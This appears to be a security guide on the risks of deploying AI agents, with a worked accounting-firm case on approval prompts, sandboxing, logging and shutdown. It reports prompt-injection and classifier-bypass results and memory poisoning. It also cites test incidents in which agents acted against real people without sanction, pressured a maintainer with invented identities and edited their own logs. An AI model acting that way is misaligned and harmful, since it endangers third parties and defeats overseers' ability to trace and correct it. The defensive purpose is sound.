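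Anthropic's strongest claim for auto mode is about prompt injection. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% even with permission checks turned off, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and provides very little evidence of what auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, not against auto mode.

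Later that month, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said got past auto mode 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. A fixed set of attacks can't show how a classifier will perform against someone who keeps changing the attack until it works.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but doesn't consider it enough. He gives the example of project instructions that tell an agent to fetch some files with a particular program before running the tests. If the program is malicious, a classifier may still classify its use as a normal step in software development.

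A second model can therefore reasonably replace routine approval prompts, but not fixed limits. OpenAI similarly advises never relying on a review model alone to prevent actions that must not happen automatically. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Which actions deserve a prompt?

A deployer can start by working out the worst thing an agent could do without anyone's approval. Approval prompts make sense for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a new supplier, deleting client records, sending confidential files outside the organisation or giving the agent more access. Reading a permitted file or running a test in a sandbox shouldn't need one, because every unnecessary prompt makes people less likely to read the next.

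OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, what it will change and where anything will be sent, not just the name of a familiar service. Suppose the accounting firm's agent is about to pay an invoice. If the approval prompt names only the payment tool, the employee has little to check. A better prompt would show the supplier, the amount and the bank account, and warn that the account has changed since the last payment.

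The platform should take the payment details in an approval prompt from the actual payment request, because a manipulated agent could write a reassuring summary. Each approval should be valid for one payment only, and any change to the amount or account should require a new one. For large payments, the prompt should also go to a device that the agent can't control.

The firm can test its approval prompts the way Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally showing employees a fake request that can't do harm. If employees approve most of the fake requests, the firm should set a fixed limit on that action or stop letting the agent do it.

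## When should an organisation use, restrict or refuse an immature tool?

Vetting, sandboxing and narrow permissions limit the harm an agent can do, but an organisation still has to decide whether to use the agent at all. The decision depends on what the agent could damage, how good the evidence is that it has been hardened, and whether the organisation could notice a failure and recover from it.

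### Three positions on adoption

One position is to refuse an immature tool until its security improves, and let others discover how it fails. OpenClaw's maintainers, for example, accepted 535 reported flaws between January and April 2026. Microsoft took this position in February, when it advised against running OpenClaw on ordinary work computers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies it to any agent whose actions an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain, saying such an agent is "not ready for deployment" in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

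Microsoft and the NCSC both reject particular ways of using agents, not agents in general. If an organisation refuses a tool without saying when the refusal would end, the refusal can outlast the problem, or a manager who wants the tool badly enough can get it overturned. A refusal works better if the organisation writes down what evidence would lead it to reconsider.

A second position is to adopt agents now, within strict limits. Six government agencies from five countries recommend this in joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on May 1. They accept that agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk work, and they tell organisations to start with that work and never to grant agents broad access. The limits reduce the benefit, because an employee who checks every draft saves less time than one who doesn't.

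The case for adopting agents widely is that delay leaves people doing work an agent could do, and employees who can't get an approved tool may install one secretly. Anthropic, which earns more when customers use Claude more, comes close to this position for coding agents. It has made auto mode the default on several plans, though it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

In June 2026, the heads of the same five countries' cyber agencies issued a joint call to action on frontier AI. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* describes its purpose as dealing with the cyber risks that frontier AI creates. Berger (2026) presents the call as encouragement to adopt the technology, but the headline, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, overstates government support for wide adoption. A company could use AI to look for flaws in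 its own systems without giving an agent access to its mailboxes.

The claim that bans drive use underground is plausible but needs better evidence. Bitdefender's detections of OpenClaw in company networks don't show whether the employers had banned it. A fair test would count installations before and after a ban, and compare them with those at similar organisations that had approved a restricted version. The six agencies give no such figures. The result would probably depend on the kind of ban. An email telling employees not to use agents relies on them to comply, whereas blocking unapproved programs from accessing company accounts makes a hidden agent much less useful.

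### What the six agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance divides the risks into five categories and gives a hypothetical case for each.

| Risk | What goes wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
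| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system starts with weak settings or checks permissions only once | A customer support agent keeps relying on old permission checks after an attacker compromises an add-on |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in a harmful way that its designers didn't intend | An agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to |
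| Structural | Connected agents and tools spread each other's errors | Overloaded agents accept invented results, then pick a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace a bad result to its cause | Several agents handle a payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one made the mistake |

The categories overlap. The agent that deleted the firewall logs misbehaved, but it could delete them only because it had write access across the file system. Narrower access would have protected the logs without anyone having to predict the request.

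The agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest looking for a simpler solution first, such as dropping a process that has little value. An organisation using an agent should give it little access at first and increase that access in stages. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". An agent that only drafts emails fits this advice better than one that also sends them, because an employee can delete a bad draft.

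The guidance sets no threshold for a low-risk task, so two firms could classify the same invoice agent differently. It also does not explain how to tell when security practices have matured. The agencies tell organisations to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access, but they also warn that gaps in current methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An organisation that accepts both statements would struggle to justify more access from test results alone.

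The agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, but they don't explain how to keep reviewers attentive. Their guidance is for readers that include governments and operators of critical infrastructure, and the agencies don't say which of their many recommendations a small firm could skip.

### Official guidance since May

The NCSC published further advice on August 20, after several incidents in which AI systems acted without permission. One occurred on July 28, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking ability. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, using several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that agents tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented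 online identities to pressure its maintainer, who caught the attempt. AISI had disabled the models' usual safeguards and left internet access open, so these results don't estimate how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

The NCSC's advice starts with how much freedom the agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes three levels: the agent only makes suggestions, it acts with a person's approval at each step, or it acts alone. Agents that act more freely need stronger controls. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC wants a named person responsible for an agent's operation and tells organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model or platform. The NCSC calls this advice interim and plans to replace it with formal guidance.

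In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to deployers. Its definition of an agent requires only a generative model and software that gives the model tools, so it covers ordinary agent platforms despite the term "super intelligence" in the title.

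The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, so prompt injection doesn't count. If an accounting firm's agent leaked a tax return because of a hostile email, that would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but it would be a control incident if the agent did so without direction from anyone. Either way, the firm would need to cut off the agent and find out what it had sent. The agencies also want organisations to define and score near misses, which would help a firm spot a weak control before it causes harm.

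Other official work is less complete. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on November 2, lists remaining tasks, including updating the agency's incident response guidelines and dividing responsibility more clearly between developers, deployers and users. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until December 18. It is also publishing a series on agent identity, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In Australia, ASD has published separate guidance on harnesses, the software around an agent's model.

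The closest European document is EN 304 223, a technical standard from the standards body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. The NCSC recommends the standard's practices for agents. ETSI is not an EU institution, so the standard isn't EU guidance.

### A decision table

An organisation can make the choice more concrete by asking how much harm an attacker could do with all of the agent's access for a day, and how strong the evidence is that the platform's maintainers have hardened it.

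Harm is limited if the organisation could undo it within two working days, could absorb the cost, and would not expose anyone's confidential information. Nobody can undo a leak, so access to client files makes the possible harm serious. Evidence is strong if every scoring-sheet item that the design relies on is at least "verified" for the version in use. Both thresholds are judgements, and an organisation can set stricter ones.

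| Possible harm | Evidence of hardening | Decision | Minimum conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Weak | Refuse | Block the tool from company accounts, record what would change the decision, and set a review date |
| Limited | Weak | Run a trial | Use a separate machine and accounts, forbid sending and paying, set an end date, name a responsible person, and test the shutdown |
| Serious | Strong | Restrict | Give the agent its own account with least privilege, require approval for actions that are hard to undo, keep logs it can't alter, and practise recovery |
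| Limited | Strong | Use normally | Add the agent to the inventory, pin its plugins, install updates promptly, and review it every six months |

The table leaves out the likelihood of an attack because nobody has good figures for it. This makes the table cautious, so an organisation that follows it will sometimes reject a tool that would never have caused trouble. Extreme cases still need a stricter rule. If misuse of some access could bankrupt the organisation, only people should have that access, however well a tool scores.

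Deployers can usually reduce the harm a tool could do much faster than they can improve the evidence about its security. A small firm can't make a maintainer commission an audit, but it can remove an agent's access to client files in an afternoon. A refusal may therefore lead to a better design. For instance, a software team that refuses to run a coding agent on its developers' computers could give it a copy of one unimportant project on a separate machine, with no keys.

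### An accounting firm's two designs

Suppose a twelve-person accounting firm wants an OpenClaw agent to read its shared mailbox and draft invoices. In this invented example, the firm sends 80 invoices a month and spends 12 minutes on each, or 16 hours a month.

In the first design, OpenClaw runs with its default settings on the office manager's computer. It can read the whole mailbox, and it uses the manager's login for the billing software, where it can create and send invoices. An attacker who manipulated it could copy clients' tax returns and bank details, then send clients invoices with a different bank account on them.

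The firm refuses this design because the possible harm is serious and the evidence of OpenClaw's security is weak. On the scoring sheet, its safe defaults are "absent" and its audit is only "claimed". Making the agent save drafts instead of sending invoices would prevent the direct billing fraud, but the client data would still be at risk.

In the second design, the agent has no access to the shared mailbox. When accountants finish a job, they send the agent a short note with the client's number, the type of work and the hours. The agent has its own mailbox, which accepts messages only from the firm's twelve addresses and can't send any. The agent runs in a sandbox on a separate computer that can reach only the agent's mailbox, the AI service and one shared folder. It turns each note into invoice lines and saves them in that folder, which contains nothing else.

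An employee checks the lines and copies them into the billing software, which adds the client's name and address and the firm's bank details from its own records. A manipulated agent could leak client numbers and hours or write a wrong amount, but it couldn't change where clients send their money. This limits the possible harm, so the firm accepts an eight-week trial.

With the new design, the firm can also estimate how much time it would lose by waiting. Writing a note takes two minutes and checking a draft takes four, so 80 invoices take eight hours instead of 16. Maintaining the agent takes two hours a month, so the firm saves six hours a month. Setup takes 16 hours, which the firm recovers in nearly three months. If it waited three months for better evidence, it would lose about 18 hours of savings, a real loss but a small one compared with leaking every client's tax records.

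Before starting, the firm should follow the six agencies' advice to look for something simpler. If half its invoices are the same every month, a template could produce them without an agent. The agent would then save four hours on the other 40 invoices but need two hours of care, so the firm would take eight months to recover the set-up time, and the trial might no longer be worthwhile.

The trial would produce about 160 drafts. If 2% of the agent's drafts had serious errors, the chance of 160 in a row without one would be 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 4%. A clean trial would therefore be good evidence that the serious error rate is below roughly 2%, provided the checkers notice errors. To test the checkers, the office manager adds a draft with a wrong amount each week, then removes it before anyone can send it. A clean trial would be poor evidence about attacks, because there might not be one in eight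 weeks.

The firm agrees in advance what it will do with the results.

| What the firm learns | What it does |
|---|---|
| The drafts are accurate, the checkers catch the planted errors, and the shutdown works | It continues with staff notes |
| The evidence for the platform's sandbox, audit and fixes also becomes strong | It lets accountants forward selected billing messages from clients, under the conditions for restricted use |
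| Checkers miss planted errors | It pauses the trial and changes how people check |
| OpenClaw has a severe flaw that affects this design and has no fix | It disconnects the agent until a fix arrives |
| The agent contacts an unexpected address, or its logs have an unexplained gap | It ends the trial and starts recovery |
| The agent saves less time than it takes to look after | It ends the trial |

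Forwarding client messages to the tool would give it confidential information and text from strangers, so the possible harm would become serious again. Eight good weeks with harmless notes would not justify that change without stronger evidence about the platform.

### Knowing what is running, and what it did

An organisation can't shut down an agent it doesn't know about. ASD recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to anything unlisted. For the accounting firm, a spreadsheet is enough. It should record each agent's owner, computer, version, plugins, accounts and keys, as well as where the agent saves its memory and how to revoke its access.

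Once a month, the office manager can compare the spreadsheet with lists of the programs connected to company accounts, the active keys at the AI provider, and the software on employees' computers. These checks may also reveal agents that employees installed without permission. Employees are more likely to declare such tools if the firm gives them a safe way to do so.

Logs need to be stored where the agent can't alter them. ICAEW reports that after someone raised the alarm, some of AISI's agents edited their earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI discovered the incident through unusual data transfers and contained it about an hour later. A transcript stored under the agent's own account would be much weaker evidence, because a manipulated agent might be able to rewrite it.

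The six agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments without write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. A small firm can get much of this protection from its mail and file providers, which may keep their own records of logins, connected programs and changes. It has to check that this logging is turned on, that the agent's account can't change the records, and how long the provider keeps them. Ninety days would be a sensible minimum, because the harmful skills in Zenity's case stayed online for about three weeks before anyone noticed.

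Provider records show what happened in an account but not what the agent read just before it acted, so the firm should also copy the platform's transcripts to storage the agent can't reach. Few people should have access to the transcripts because they can contain secrets.

### Shutting down and recovering

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connections to the network and the model. The accounting firm should be able to shut its agent down from a phone or another computer. The person on duty disables the agent's mail and file accounts, ends their open sessions, cancels the AI provider's key and disconnects the agent's computer. They wipe the computer later, because wiping it could destroy evidence.

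A shutdown test has to check more than whether the program closed. The office manager also sends a note after the shutdown to confirm that no draft appears, then tries the old keys from a different computer to confirm that the services reject them. A second employee should do the next test, so that someone else knows how to shut the program down if something goes wrong while the manager is on holiday.

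To recover, the firm should first replace every credential the agent could reach, even if the logs don't show the agent using it. The NCSC includes API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and logged-in sessions in an agent's "blast radius". The firm should work from a clean computer, as malware on the old one could also record the new credentials. Changing a password isn't always enough, because some services leave existing sessions and connected programs active.

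The firm should then reinstall the agent's computer instead of trying to remove individual malicious files. It can reinstall the platform from an official release and any plugins from approved copies. A backup is safe to restore only if it dates from before the compromise, which may have happened days before the first warning sign.

Saved memory should be inspected separately because it can carry an attack into a new session. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to remember that "the finance team has approved invoices to this address". Replacing every key would leave that sentence in place, and the agent could act on it the next day. The firm should keep a copy of the memory as evidence, start with an empty one, and add back only the entries it needs after reading each as raw text. It should check standing instruction files, scheduled tasks, hooks and the list of MCP servers in the same way.

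The firm also has to look for damage elsewhere, such as new mail-forwarding rules, altered files and incorrect invoices. ICAEW describes a breach in August 2026 at Beacon, a company that stores supporter records for charities. Beacon couldn't tell exactly what the attackers had accessed, so it advised customers to assume the attackers had downloaded everything. An accounting firm with incomplete logs should make the same assumption when it decides whether to inform clients, its insurer and the data protection regulator.

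NIST, NSA and CISA advise verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. For the firm, this means fixing whatever let the attacker in, repeating the sandbox and shutdown tests, and running the agent on invented notes before real ones.

### What a small organisation can afford

The accounting firm's 16 hours of set-up and two hours a month could cover the essential controls. The times below are planning estimates for the second design.

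| Control | Affordable version | Set-up | Each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A freshly installed spare computer, separate accounts and a tested sandbox | 12 hours | 30 minutes for updates |
| Inventory | A spreadsheet compared with the lists of connected programs and keys | 1 hour | 20 minutes |
| Logs | Provider records and copied transcripts, checked every week | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Shutdown and recovery | One page of instructions, a clean backup and a test every three months | 2 hours | 10 minutes |

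ICAEW says the NCSC meant its August advice for small organisations as well as large ones. ICAEW also recommends training employees with situations from their own jobs. An organisation of twelve people could spend an hour looking at a manipulated invoice and practising whom to call.

Some of the six agencies' other recommendations are beyond a firm of this size, such as regular attack tests by specialists, several independent monitoring systems, and cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code. Anthropic's plugin scanning is also a poor fit, because the firm is smaller than the Enterprise plan's minimum. The firm can avoid much of the need for these protections by installing no third-party plugins and keeping client data away from the agent. If nobody can spare two hours a month to look after the agent, the firm should refuse the second design too.
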